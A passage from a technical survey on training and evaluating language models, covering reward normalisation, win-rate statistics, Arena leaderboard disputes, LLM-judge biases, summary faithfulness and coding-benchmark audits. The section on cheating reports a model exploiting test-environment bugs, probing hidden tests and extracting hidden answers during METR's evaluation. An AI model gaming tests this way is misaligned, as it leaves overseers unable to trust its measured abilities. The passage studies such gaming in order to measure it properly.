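The alternative to training in stages is to mix prompts from several tasks in one run. According to Wang and colleagues, the developers of DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 did this for their reasoning tasks. Because every task stays in training, a policy that starts to lose a skill will soon get lower rewards on that task, and training can correct the loss. In a staged run, the loss may go unnoticed until the next evaluation.

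Yang and colleagues combine the two approaches. They train on several tasks together if the responses have similar formats and take about the same time to check, and if the tasks interfere little with one another. High-priority domains still get their own training stages.

The published scores don't show which approach is better. Nemotron-Cascade's 8-billion-parameter model and Qwen3 8B started from the same pre-trained model. The Nemotron model scored higher on LiveCodeBench v5 (74.3 compared with 61.2) but lower on tool calling (64.4 compared with 68.1). However, the two models also had different SFT data, and the Nemotron model already scored 59.2 on LiveCodeBench after SFT alone. A fair test would train the same SFT model twice, once in stages and once with the tasks mixed, using the same prompts, rewards and amount of compute.

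### Rewards on different scales

In a mixed run, each task's reward has its own scale. The reward model CodeScaler gave correct programs an average score of 10.94 and incorrect ones 3.77. Suppose a batch contains one program of each kind with these scores, plus a good and a bad chat reply that another reward model scores 1 and 0. The table shows the advantages calculated by subtracting the average reward and dividing by the standard deviation, once across the whole batch and once within each task.

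| Response | Reward | Advantage, whole batch | Advantage, within the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct program | 10.94 | +1.64 | +1 |
| Incorrect program | 3.77 | −0.04 | −1 |
| Good chat reply | 1 | −0.68 | +1 |
| Bad chat reply | 0 | −0.92 | −1 |

With the whole-batch calculation, training would make the good reply less probable and leave the incorrect program's probability almost unchanged. The good reply gets a negative advantage only because the chat scores are lower overall. The zero point of a reward model's scores is arbitrary, so this difference does not reflect quality.

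PPO's value function can correct for the higher rewards on code prompts by learning to predict them. But the gap between the good and bad responses would still be 7.17 points for code and 1 point for chat, so code would have about seven times as much influence on the update. Normalising rewards within each task removes both problems.

GRPO goes further and normalises the rewards for each prompt separately, so multiplying all the rewards for a prompt by the same positive number, or adding a constant to them, leaves the advantages unchanged. When Wang, Gan and colleagues trained policies with GRAM, they instead standardised new reward scores using the average and variance of the last 1,000. In a mixed run, each task would need its own list of recent scores, or the problem in the table would return.

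GRAM's reward also has the same range for every task. It is the probability, according to the reward model, that a response is better than a second response from the same policy, so it lies between 0 and 1. To reduce bias towards the response that comes first, GRAM averages the results for both orders. A common range doesn't guarantee that each task has equal influence on training, though. If most chat replies score between 0.4 and 0.6 while programs score close to 0 or 1, code will still dominate training unless the developer normalises the rewards.

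The same problem arises when one response has several rewards, such as a test result and a readability score. If a developer adds the rewards and then normalises the total, the reward with the larger spread mostly determines the result. Normalising the rewards separately before adding them, as GDPO and MRTPO do, is safer.

Normalising discards the size of the differences between scores. If two chat replies score 2.00 and 2.02, their advantages are −1 and +1, the same as for a program that fails and one that passes. When the small difference is only noise in the reward model, the language model is trained on that noise.

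Even with normalised rewards, tasks can have unequal influence, because a code problem contributes nothing to the GRPO update if its programs all pass or all fail, while nearly every chat prompt scored by a reward model contributes. Suppose half the prompts in a batch are code problems, and the policy writes eight programs per problem, each with a 1 percent chance of passing. Only about 8 percent of the code problems will have both a pass and a failure, so code will supply only about 7 percent of the prompts that affect the update. A developer who wants equal influence can count the prompts with non-zero advantages in each task and adjust the mixture as the policy improves.

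## Evaluating dialogue and summaries

A developer who trains one policy on several tasks has to evaluate each task separately, since a gain in dialogue can hide a loss in summarisation. The usual evidence for both tasks is a win rate, and its reliability depends on how the evaluators compared the outputs and what the judge could check.

### Running a pairwise comparison

A careful comparison of two policies goes roughly like this:

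1. The evaluators choose prompts that resemble what users will ask and that neither policy saw in training. They fix the number of prompts before looking at any results.
2. Each policy writes one response per prompt, with the same length limit and sampling settings.
3. The judge sees the two responses in random order, without the models' names.
4. The judge picks one or declares a tie.
5. The evaluators report wins, ties and losses, with a confidence interval.

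Random order matters because judges often favour one position. Suppose a judge picks the first response regardless of content in 30 percent of cases and judges fairly in the rest. A policy that would win 70 percent of the time under a fair judge would win 79 percent if its responses always came first and 49 percent if they always came second. With random order it would win 64 percent. The bias no longer favours either policy, but it still moves the result towards 50 percent. With an LLM judge, evaluators can run every pair in both orders and count a tie when the verdict flips.

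The number of prompts determines how precise the win rate is. When Chai and colleagues compared their smaller dialogue policies, GPT-4 preferred the one trained with macro actions for 58 percent of 50 prompts, or 29 wins. The usual 95 percent interval is

$$0.58 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.58 \times 0.42}{50}} = 0.58 \pm 0.14$$

or roughly 44 to 72 percent. The result fits a policy that is slightly worse than its rival, and it also fits one that wins almost three times in four. To have an 80 percent chance of telling a true win rate of 58 percent from an even match, evaluators need about 300 prompts.

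The treatment of ties can change the win rate. Suppose a policy has 29 wins, 6 ties and 15 losses in 50 comparisons. Its win rate is 58 percent if ties count as failures to win, 64 percent if each counts as half a win, and 66 percent if evaluators drop them. Counting ties as failures to win also makes the rate hard to interpret, because two equally good policies would both score below 50 percent. Evaluators should choose a rule before they see the verdicts and publish the numbers of wins, ties and losses.

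Four judges per prompt give 200 verdicts on 50 prompts, but these carry less information than verdicts on 200 different prompts, because when one judge dislikes a response, the others usually do too. Evaluators should therefore calculate the confidence interval from the variation between prompts. This interval covers only the uncertainty from the choice of prompts. A judge who always prefers long answers will still do so on another 50 prompts, and a second training run with a different random seed might produce a better or worse policy.

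### Public voting

The best-known evaluation of chat models is Arena, a website that started in 2023 as Chatbot Arena. It relies on visitors instead of hired judges. Each visitor types a prompt, reads replies from two anonymous models and votes for one. The site then fits the Bradley–Terry formula to all the votes, estimating one strength per model instead of one reward per response. Two models' scores can be compared even if the models were never paired, as long as a chain of matchups with other models connects them.

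Voters have a large advantage over annotators because they wrote the prompt and know what they wanted. But they often can't tell whether a confident answer is true, and nobody chose them to represent users in general. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that models can overfit to the formats and subjects popular on the site.

Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, the site's policy as of April 2026, requires at least 1,000 votes before a model appears on the leaderboard. With 1,000 votes against evenly matched opponents of known strength, the 95 percent confidence interval is about 22 rating points either way, or 3 percentage points in win rate. Neighbouring models' ratings often differ by less than that. The site now also publishes a rank spread, the range of places a model could occupy given all the models' intervals.

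### Correcting for length and style

Voters and LLM judges both tend to like long, heavily formatted answers. In August 2024, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added style to the formula. For length alone, it becomes

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\big(\beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma z\big), \qquad z = \frac{\ell_A - \ell_B}{\ell_A + \ell_B}$$

Here $\beta_A$ and $\beta_B$ are the strengths of the two models, and $\ell_A$ and $\ell_B$ are the lengths of their answers in tokens. The regression estimates $\gamma$, the effect of being longer, together with the strengths. Because the difference in length is divided by the total length, 20 extra tokens matter little when the answers have 520 and 500 tokens ($z = 0.02$), but much more when they have 40 and 20 ($z = 0.33$). If $\gamma$ were 1 and the two models were equally strong, the 40-token answer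 would win 58 percent of the time. The full regression has similar terms for headers, bold text and lists, but length had by far the largest effect.

After the correction, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini, two small models that had ranked surprisingly high, dropped below most of the leading models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose. On hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved into a tie for first and Llama 3.1 405B reached third.

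In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and colleagues later added the number of emojis and the emotional tone of the answer to the correction. The same correction doesn't suit every kind of chat. In August 2025 the site's operators found that style affected votes differently when models searched the web, and they went back to uncorrected scores for the web-search leaderboard.

*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) introduced a similar method for AlpacaEval, the automatic chat benchmark whose scores appear in earlier sections. For each model, a regression predicts the judge's preference from the instruction, the model and the difference in length between its answer and the baseline's. The length-controlled win rate is the average prediction with the effect of the length difference removed. The correction can reverse the ranking of two methods, as it did for OTPO and DPO with Llama 3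 8B Instruct.

According to *RainbowPO* (2024), length control raised the correlation between AlpacaEval's ranking of models and Chatbot Arena's from 0.93 to 0.98. Arena did not yet correct votes for style when the method came out, so length probably influenced the LLM judge more than it influenced the voters.

Removing the effect of length can also remove some of the effect of quality. A reasoning problem may need a worked explanation, which makes the answer both longer and better, and a regression on past votes can't fully separate the two. Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, attribute part of the judge's preference for length to the amount of information in the answer. They suggest comparing each answer with a reference answer of similar length. This is easier to interpret than a statistical adjustment, but it would not penalise a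 policy that always writes too much, because its answers would be compared with equally long ones.

### The dispute over the leaderboard

In 2025 the site's leaderboard came under heavier criticism over which developers could test which models. In April, it listed a version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta had customised to appeal to human voters. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces, Arena's operators said that Meta should have made this clearer. They also added the publicly released version to the leaderboard.

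Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, then argued that the problem was systematic. Several of them work at Cohere, which also competes on the leaderboard. They found that a few companies tested many unreleased variants on the site and could choose to publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4.

Picking the highest of several noisy scores overstates the winner's quality. If all the variants are equally good and each score has a standard error of $s$, the highest of 10 scores will be about $1.5s$ too high on average, and the highest of 50 about $2.2s$. Singh and colleagues tested this by submitting two identical copies of a Cohere model to the site. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models between them.

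Arena replied that the two confidence intervals overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. That is correct, but ordinary noise is exactly what a company exploits when it submits several variants and keeps the best score. The more useful disagreement concerns the size of the effect:

| Point in dispute | Singh and colleagues | Arena's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from private testing | About 100 points from 10 variants in one passage, about 50 points from 20 in another, both simulated | About 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes arrive |
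| Access to private testing | A few preferred companies | Any company may submit variants, and large ones have more to submit |
| Share of data going to open models | 8.9 percent for fully open-source models, 29.7 percent for models with only open weights | 40.9 percent for open models |
| Benefit of training on the site's data | Win rate on ArenaHard rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent | ArenaHard has 500 fixed prompts and an LLM judge, so it is not the leaderboard |

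Arena's figure of 11 points is what the highest-scoring of 50 equally good variants would gain by chance if each score had a standard error of 5 points, which is plausible for 3,000 votes. A gain of that size would raise a model's chance of beating an equal from 50 to 51.6 percent. The simulated gain is larger because the simulated variants differ in quality, and it depends on how much they differ. When variants differ, the chosen one really is better at winning votes, so it will keep part of its lead when new votes are collected.

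The two sides disagree about open models mostly because they define them differently. The critics' two categories add up to 38.6 percent, close to Arena's figure. The critics' training experiment is harder to dismiss. Replacing 70 percent of a fixed training set with data from the site more than doubled the win rate on prompts from the same site but helped little on other tasks. Arena points out that no humans voted in the experiment, but the result is consistent with the worry about overfitting.

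The operators have changed some of their rules. Since September 2025, a model that its developer tested anonymously keeps a "preliminary" label until enough people have voted on it after its release. The site also filters out users with abnormal voting patterns and publishes a list of retired models. Singh and colleagues had asked the operators to publish every score and to cap the number of private variants, for instance at three at a time, but the April 2026 policy requires neither. Companies may still test several unreleased variants, receive the results privately and withdraw a model. They also receive conversation data from the tests.

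### Language models as judges

Few researchers can collect thousands of human votes, so most of the win rates in this literature come from an LLM judge. The simplest way to check the judge is to have people judge some of the same pairs and count how often they agree with it.

Chai and colleagues did this for their TL;DR summaries, with 50 pairs per model size. GPT-4 and people agreed in 58 percent of cases for the 2-billion-parameter policies and 64 percent for the 7-billion ones. Chai and colleagues take this as support for their evaluation, but both judges preferred the macro-action policy most of the time, so they would often have agreed by accident. With the smaller policies' win rates of 78 and 74 percent, no ties and unrelated verdicts on individual summaries, they would match

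$$0.78 \times 0.74 + 0.22 \times 0.26 = 63\%$$

of the time. The same calculation gives 64 percent for the larger policies, and ties could lower the two figures to about 58 and 59. The observed agreement is therefore no better than chance. With only 50 pairs, it could also hide a moderate real agreement, since the interval around 58 percent again runs from 44 to 72.

Rafailov and colleagues had a larger sample on the same dataset, with 272 human judgements comparing DPO with PPO. GPT-4 agreed with people 67 or 70 percent of the time, depending on its instructions. Chance agreement would be about 50 percent, because the two policies were closely matched. Two people agreed with each other 65 percent of the time, so GPT-4 predicted a person's judgement about as well as another person did.

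The instructions had a larger effect on the win rate. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries in 47 percent of cases when asked only for the better summary. When the prompt also mentioned concision, that rose to 54 percent, changing DPO from the losing algorithm to the winning one. People preferred DPO's summaries in 58 percent of cases.

AlpacaEval's developers had far more data, about 20,000 human annotations. Its correlation of 0.98 with Chatbot Arena measures how similarly the two rank models, rather than how often the judge agrees with people on individual pairs. Suppose a judge matches people on 65 percent of pairs and makes its mistakes at random. A model that people prefer 60 percent of the time will then win 53 percent of the judge's verdicts. That lead would be too small to detect on 50 prompts but clear on several thousand, so the judge could still rank models well. Only random mistakes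 average out, and if the judge has a fixed bias, a larger sample makes the effect of that bias look more certain.

Several studies have found systematic biases in LLM judges and preference models. *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer et al., 2025) reports that LLM judges prioritise style over factual accuracy and safety, and that their preferences do not correlate with concrete measures of safety, knowledge and instruction following. *From Lists to Emojis* finds that preference models favour lists, links, bold text and emojis, and that adding biased examples making up less than 1 percent of the training data can create this kind of bias.

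A judge model's accuracy also depends on how its judgments are obtained. Zhou and Li tested several methods with the same small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on the style-matching pairs in RMGAP. The model picked the right response in 44 percent of pairs when it graded each response separately, and in 58 percent when it ranked all four at once. Two methods that derived a score from the model's token probabilities reached 61 and 67 percent. Ties probably lowered the 44 percent figure, as they did LMUnit's score on pairs of programs.

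As a precaution, evaluators should label a few hundred pairs of outputs from the policies under test by hand, then compare the judge model's results with the human labels, both on individual pairs and on the overall win rate. The judge should also come from a different model family than the policies, because models tend to favour their own writing.

### What single-turn tests miss

AlpacaEval tests one reply to one instruction, and Chai and colleagues also evaluated single-turn dialogue. Many of an assistant's faults appear only in later turns. For example, a user might mention a nut allergy in the first message and ask for a dessert recipe in the eighth. An assistant that considers only the last message could suggest an almond cake, which would be dangerous for this user. Single-turn tests also undervalue clarifying questions, because the user has no chance to reply and a lucky guess usually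 scores higher.

Longer conversations are hard to compare because they go in different directions after the first reply. Evaluators can give both models the same transcript and compare only the next reply, but then at least one model is continuing from replies it did not write. They can instead have people talk to each model separately and rate the whole conversation, but this takes longer, and the rating depends on what the user asked as well as on the model's quality.

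Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* describes an attempt at the first method. Since March 2026, the site has turned 10 percent of ordinary chat sessions into comparisons between two random models. The prompts tend to be longer and harder than usual, and more of them involve coding. Voters also showed two new biases, favouring the reply on the left and models from the same company as the model that had written the earlier turns. The operators now estimate both effects in the Bradley–Terry regression and remove them, as they do with length. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a rival arena that also places comparisons inside conversations and corrects for how long each reply took to load.

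Another approach looks for signs of trouble in the conversation itself. In June 2026 the same site added a leaderboard for models that carry out tasks, based partly on how often users had to retry or expressed disapproval. One of its scores originally measured whether a model fixed a mistake immediately after the user corrected it. Models could therefore get credit only after making mistakes, and those that made more had more chances to get it. In September the operators changed the score to count every turn they could judge.

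### Summaries and word overlap

A summary can be compared with its source, so a patient reader can check whether a claim such as "Omar broke the laptop" is in the original post. Much of what makes a chat reply good depends on what the user wants, which may not be written down, as with the two explanations of armed robbery in RMGAP. Readers of summaries also want different things, but they differ mostly about which facts to include, and the accuracy of each fact doesn't depend on the reader.

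For a long time, researchers scored summaries without looking at the source. ROUGE, the standard family of measures, counts the words or word sequences that a summary shares with a human-written reference. ROUGE-1 counts single words, and ROUGE-2 pairs of neighbouring words. The scores below combine the share of the summary's words found in the reference with the share of the reference's words found in the summary. The reference is "My roommate Omar broke my laptop and won't pay for it."

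| Summary | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 |
|---|---|---|
| My roommate Carl broke my laptop and won't pay for it. | 0.91 | 0.80 |
| Omar, who I live with, wrecked my computer and refuses to cover the cost. | 0.24 | 0 |

Overlap metrics can give an excellent score to a summary that blames the wrong person and almost nothing to an accurate one that is worded differently from the reference. Averaging over many summaries helps if the wording varies at random, but preference training shifts the wording systematically away from the references. The references can also be worse than the policy's own summaries, as they often were on TL;DR, so a policy that improves on them may well lose overlap.

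Stiennon and colleagues found that ROUGE agreed with their labellers on about 57 percent of pairs when both summaries came from supervised models. When both came from a preference-trained model, agreement fell to about 50 percent, the same as guessing. ROUGE is still an easy way to notice that a policy has broken down, but it can't show which of two good policies is better.

### Checking a summary claim by claim

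A summary is *faithful* if the source supports everything in it. To check this, evaluators, or a language model working for them, proceed in three steps:

1. They split the summary into claims that can each be true or false alone. The reference above contains at least three: the author has a roommate called Omar, Omar broke the author's laptop, and Omar won't pay.
2. They compare each claim with the source and mark it as supported, contradicted or absent. A claim that is true in the world but missing from the source counts as unsupported.
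3. They report the share of supported claims, the share of summaries without any unsupported claim, or both.

How evaluators split a summary into claims affects its score. If the summary says "Carl" instead of "Omar", that one wrong word makes all three claims fail. If the evaluators write "the roommate" in the other claims, as in "the roommate broke the laptop", only the claim about the name fails. Splitting can also hide an error. Suppose a post says that its author was ill and left a job, but gives no reason for leaving. The summary "I quit because I was ill" is unsupported, yet "I quit" and "I was ill" both pass if the evaluators check them separately.

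An LLM judge should do better when asked about one claim at a time, because in an overall verdict a polished style can make up for an error. *Style Over Substance* (2025) found that judges rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. Scoring accuracy separately from other qualities significantly improved LLM-based evaluation, especially for factual accuracy, but did not significantly improve evaluation by crowdworkers.

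Model judges still miss errors, as Gemini 2.5 Pro did on about a quarter of the factuality questions in RewardBench 2. Those questions don't include a source text to check against, so the result is only a rough guide to how well judges catch errors in summaries.

For summaries, a judge has two error rates that matter. Suppose it catches 80 percent of unsupported claims and wrongly flags 5 percent of supported ones. Among 1,000 claims, of which 50 are unsupported, it will flag 40 correctly and about 48 by mistake. More than half of its alarms are false, and the policy appears to invent 8.8 percent of its claims instead of 5. If $f$ is the share of claims flagged, $d$ the detection rate and $a$ the false-alarm rate, the true share of unsupported claims is

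$$u = \frac{f - a}{d - a}$$

To use this formula, evaluators have to measure $d$ and $a$ on claims that people have checked. Inserting errors into good summaries is a quick way to get test cases, but a changed name or salary is probably easier to spot than the errors policies make, such as reporting a plan as something that has already happened. The test set should therefore include errors made by the policies under comparison. If the rates differ between policies, as they may when one writes vaguer claims, each policy needs its own estimates.

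A policy can get a perfect faithfulness score by writing very little. "Someone's laptop broke" is supported by the post about Omar but leaves out nearly everything its author cares about. To measure coverage, evaluators can list the post's main points before they see any summaries, then count how many each summary includes. Two people may list different points, so the coverage check still needs several readers per post.

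## Evaluating code

Code should be easier to evaluate than dialogue or summaries because a computer can run a program and check its output. But in 2026 OpenAI found faulty tasks in two widely used coding benchmarks, and even perfect tests would not show whether programmers like the code.

### What a passing test establishes

A passed test shows only that the program gave the expected results for the tested inputs on one machine. A correct program may also fail a test that requires something the task description didn't specify.

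SWE-bench, a 2023 benchmark, tests how well models can change existing software. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains the procedure. Each problem comes from an issue, such as a bug report, that the developers of an open-source Python project have already resolved. The model gets the issue's text and the project's files from before the fix, and has to change the code to resolve the issue. Evaluators then run two sets of tests that the model can't see. The first fails on the old code and should pass after a correct fix. The second passes on the old code and should still pass, to check that the change hasn't broken anything else. The model gets credit only if every test passes. SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro are later benchmarks of the same kind.

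A score also depends on how many programs the system may write. Pass@1 can mean that a system writes one program per problem, as most readers will assume, or that it writes several and submits one. The FunPRM scores from Zhang and colleagues are of the second kind, with eight programs per problem. Adding tests can also lower the score of a fixed set of programs, but never raise it, because a program has to pass all of them.

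The tools a model may use can make a larger difference. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, examined how Claude Opus 4.8 solved tasks in SWE-bench Pro. According to a blog summary by the software vendor Hyrax (2026), the model had retrieved the existing fix from the project's history or the web in 63 percent of its successes. When Cursor sealed the history and restricted internet access, the model's score fell from 87.1 to 73.0 percent.

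Retrieved fixes made up about 55 points of the original score, but the restrictions lowered that score by only 14 points, so the model could apparently solve most of those tasks without looking up the answer. Allowing web search is reasonable in itself, since programmers use it too, but a new bug has no published fix to find.

Hardware can affect results, so the Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* documents the machines used. The researchers first checked their setup by reproducing the score that OpenAI had reported for GPT-5.4.

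### OpenAI's two audits

SWE-bench Verified was an attempt to fix the faulty benchmark SWE-bench. In 2024, software engineers working with OpenAI reviewed 1,699 SWE-bench problems and kept 500 that seemed fair. By early 2026, progress had slowed, and the best score had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the benchmark caused the remaining failures.

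The auditors took 138 problems that o3, an OpenAI model, did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one. In February 2026, OpenAI reported serious faults in 59.4 percent of them, or 82 problems:

- In 35.5 percent, the tests were too narrow and required a particular implementation. One problem asked for a tool to read Python's type hints, and its tests imported a function called `get_annotation`. The description never mentioned that name, so a correct solution with a different function name would fail.
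- In 18.8 percent, the tests were too wide and checked for things that the description left out. In one case the original developers had fixed three bugs at once. The benchmark described one of them but tested all three.
- The remaining 5.1 percent had other faults.

The auditors picked problems that models often failed, so the 59.4 percent figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. If the other 362 problems were all sound, 16.4 percent of the benchmark's problems would be faulty. Looking only at failures is also a poor way to find tests that are too weak, because a wrong program that passes such a test counts as a success.

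OpenAI also found that models had been trained on some of the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the auditors considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description didn't mention, and the model's reasoning shows that it had learned of the parameter from the project's release notes. Those 31 problems account for 6.2 percentage points on the 500-problem benchmark, slightly more than the six-month gain that had prompted the audit. When another model prompted GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for memorised material, each reproduced details of some problems or their fixes.

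OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. It withdrew that recommendation in July in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. This second audit covered SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks. An automated filter checked the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks for closer review. AI agents then ran tests and inspected the project's files for the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final judgement. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4 percent of the public tasks. Five engineers also examined each flagged task, and their review found 249 broken tasks (34.1 percent). OpenAI therefore estimates that about 30 percent of the public tasks are broken.

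Again, some tests were too strict, and some descriptions left out requirements or pointed to the wrong behaviour. This audit also found tests so weak that an incomplete fix could pass, which the engineers named as the main fault in 9.4 percent of the benchmark, against 4.1 percent in the agent-assisted review. People therefore seem better at noticing what a test leaves out, or at least more willing to object to it.

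The 445 tasks that passed the filter did not get this closer review, so the true share could be higher. In *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, a programmer who audited the whole set estimates that 15 to 24 percent of the tasks are unsolvable because their descriptions are ambiguous or their tests are too narrow. Without the tasks whose main fault was weak tests, OpenAI's two counts fall to about 23 and 25 percent, so the audits roughly agree.

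### How a score can exceed the share of sound tasks

In eight months, the best pass rate on the public tasks of SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent. If about 30 percent of the tasks are broken, only about 70 percent are sound, so the best model must have passed some broken ones. The table shows the fewest broken tasks it could have passed under each of OpenAI's counts.

| | Agent-assisted review | Engineers |
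|---|---|---|
| Broken tasks | 200 | 249 |
| Sound tasks | 531 | 482 |
| Tasks passed at 80.3 percent | 587 | 587 |
| Broken tasks passed, at least | 56 | 105 |
| Broken tasks with weak tests as the main fault | 30 | 69 |

A model may still be able to pass a broken task. Weak tests make a task easier, but under either count too few tasks have them to explain the score. A model that passed every sound task and every weakly tested one would still need at least 26 or 36 more passes, depending on the count. These could come from tasks with strict tests or poor descriptions if the model guessed what the original developers had done, perhaps from the style of the surrounding code.

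A model that passes a coding test could have already known the answer or looked it up. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, dropped SWE-bench Pro after finding that some models had copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

Hyrax calls the 70 percent mark a "noise ceiling", but a model can score above it. The total alone also doesn't show how well a model does on sound tasks. Under the agent-assisted count, a model could score 80.3 percent by passing all 531 sound tasks and 56 broken ones, or by passing all 200 broken tasks and only 387 (73 percent) of the sound ones. A lead of a few points between two strong models could therefore come entirely from broken tasks.

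### When the model cheats

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had a similar problem with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 (METR, 2026). METR measures a model's *50% time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The test uses more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

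METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had evaluated with the same basic agent software.

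The estimated time horizon depends on what evaluators do with these attempts:

| Cheating attempts count as | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Nothing (METR discards them) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

Suppose that a model attempts a long task ten times, succeeding honestly three times, failing honestly three times and passing by cheating four times. Its success rate is 30 percent if cheating counts as failure, 50 percent if evaluators discard those attempts and 70 percent if cheating counts as success. The rule for counting cheating therefore determines whether the task falls within the model's time horizon.

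Each rule also has its own bias. Counting cheating as failure can underestimate what the model could do honestly, because it may have cheated on tasks it was able to solve. Counting cheating as success overestimates this unless the model could have solved all of those tasks honestly. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate, which is why the upper limit of the interval is 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

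METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It believes the model's abilities were not far beyond those of its best competitors, based on the long-term trend and other benchmark results that OpenAI shared. OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post, but METR says this didn't change its conclusions.

METR notes that the amount of cheating probably also depends on the wording of the tasks and the instructions in the agent software. A developer who compares a policy before and after preference training should therefore keep the wording and instructions the same, and report scores with and without the suspicious passes. Otherwise, a policy that has learned to exploit tests may look like a better programmer.

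### Correctness, instructions and votes

A program can pass sound tests without cheating and still not be what the user wanted. For example, if a user asks for a function that calculates Fibonacci numbers with a loop, a recursive function can return all the right numbers without meeting the request.

In *SWE-IF* (originally titled *Vibe Checker*), Zhong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) studied how much such requests matter. They wrote 30 instructions that a program can check, such as keeping every line under 80 characters, limiting the number of branches in a function or documenting the code in a certain format. They added five to each of 1,140 practical tasks from BigCodeBench and 1,055 contest problems from LiveCodeBench, and tested 31 models.

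When a prompt for a practical task contained all five instructions, the best model, Claude 4 Opus, followed all of them only 46.75 percent of the time. It followed each instruction 85.6 percent of the time, and $0.856^5$ is 46 percent, so the score is about what we would expect if its mistakes were independent. Overall, models had the most trouble with documentation and nearly always followed the instructions for handling errors.

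The instructions also made programs less likely to work, although they did not change what the programs were supposed to do. On the practical tasks, models solved about 6 percent fewer tasks on average when they got all five instructions at once, and about 9 percent fewer when they got them one at a time and revised the program after each. But Claude 4 Opus solved about 2 percent more tasks with all five instructions in one prompt. Models followed the instructions better when they got them one at a time, so a developer who tests only one format could miss either a loss of correctness or a failure to follow instructions.

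Zhong and colleagues then compared these results with more than 800,000 votes on coding prompts from Arena. They gave each model a combined score

$$S = \alpha\,\mathrm{IF} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{Func}$$

where IF is the share of single instructions that the model followed and Func is its pass@1 without added instructions. They varied $\alpha$ and measured how closely the scores matched the models' ratings on Arena. The best match always came from a mixture. For the practical tasks, an ordinary correlation was highest with a weight of 0.4 on instructions, and a correlation of ranks was highest with a weight of 0.7. When they used only one of the two measures, following instructions predicted the ranking better for practical tasks, and correctness predicted it better for contest problems.

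The result supports measuring both, but it is weaker evidence about what voters want than it may seem. The range of $\alpha$ includes 0 and 1, so the best mixture can never do worse than either measure alone on the same data. A fairer test would choose $\alpha$ with some of the models and check it on the rest. Visitors voted on replies to their own prompts, which did not contain the 30 instructions. Models that follow formatting rules well may be better in other ways that voters noticed.

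The difference between the two kinds of task may be partly due to the benchmarks. Correctness may have predicted votes less well on BigCodeBench because that benchmark doesn't separate strong models clearly. Seven leading models scored 46 to 52 percent on it, with GPT-5 last, but 64 to 85 percent on LiveCodeBench.

### Developers comparing code

Arena's voters often judge code in a chat window. Copilot Arena instead collects choices from developers while they work. It is an extension for the VS Code editor that shows two completions for the place where the developer is typing. Like Arena's voters, these developers know what they wanted. Copilot Arena's rankings of models correlated weakly or even negatively with popular test-based benchmarks, and Zhong and colleagues cite this as evidence that tests fail to measure something important.

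A busy developer may accept the first completion without reading the second. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026) therefore keeps only cases where the developer accepted the second one. This removes many careless choices, but the preferred completion is then always second. Anyone who uses such data to test an LLM judge has to shuffle the order, or a judge that always picks the second completion will get a perfect score.

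For a website or a game, people need to try the result as well as read the code. BigCodeArena lets them do both and has published 4,731 conversations with votes on 10 models. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) uses this data to argue that code remains hard to evaluate even when judges can run it, because their preferences also depend on readability, efficiency and interface design. If the votes were spread evenly over the 45 pairs of models, each pair would have about 105 votes, and the confidence interval for two evenly matched models would extend almost 10 percentage points either way.

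The rules for filtering votes affect what the votes measure. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026) uses 6,858 comparisons of websites from Arena's Code Arena. It includes only cases in which both sites built successfully and the user spent one to ten minutes with them and chose a winner. These rules are a sensible way to get careful judgements of design, but they exclude cases in which one model's code doesn't build.

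Automatic test scores can closely match human preferences about web applications if the tests cover enough of what users do. The scores from *WebCraftBench* (2026) matched human preferences for 168 of 197 pairs, or 85.3 percent, and most disagreements were over pairs with similar scores. However, six annotators had reviewed and corrected the original votes, so this figure may overstate agreement with ordinary users.

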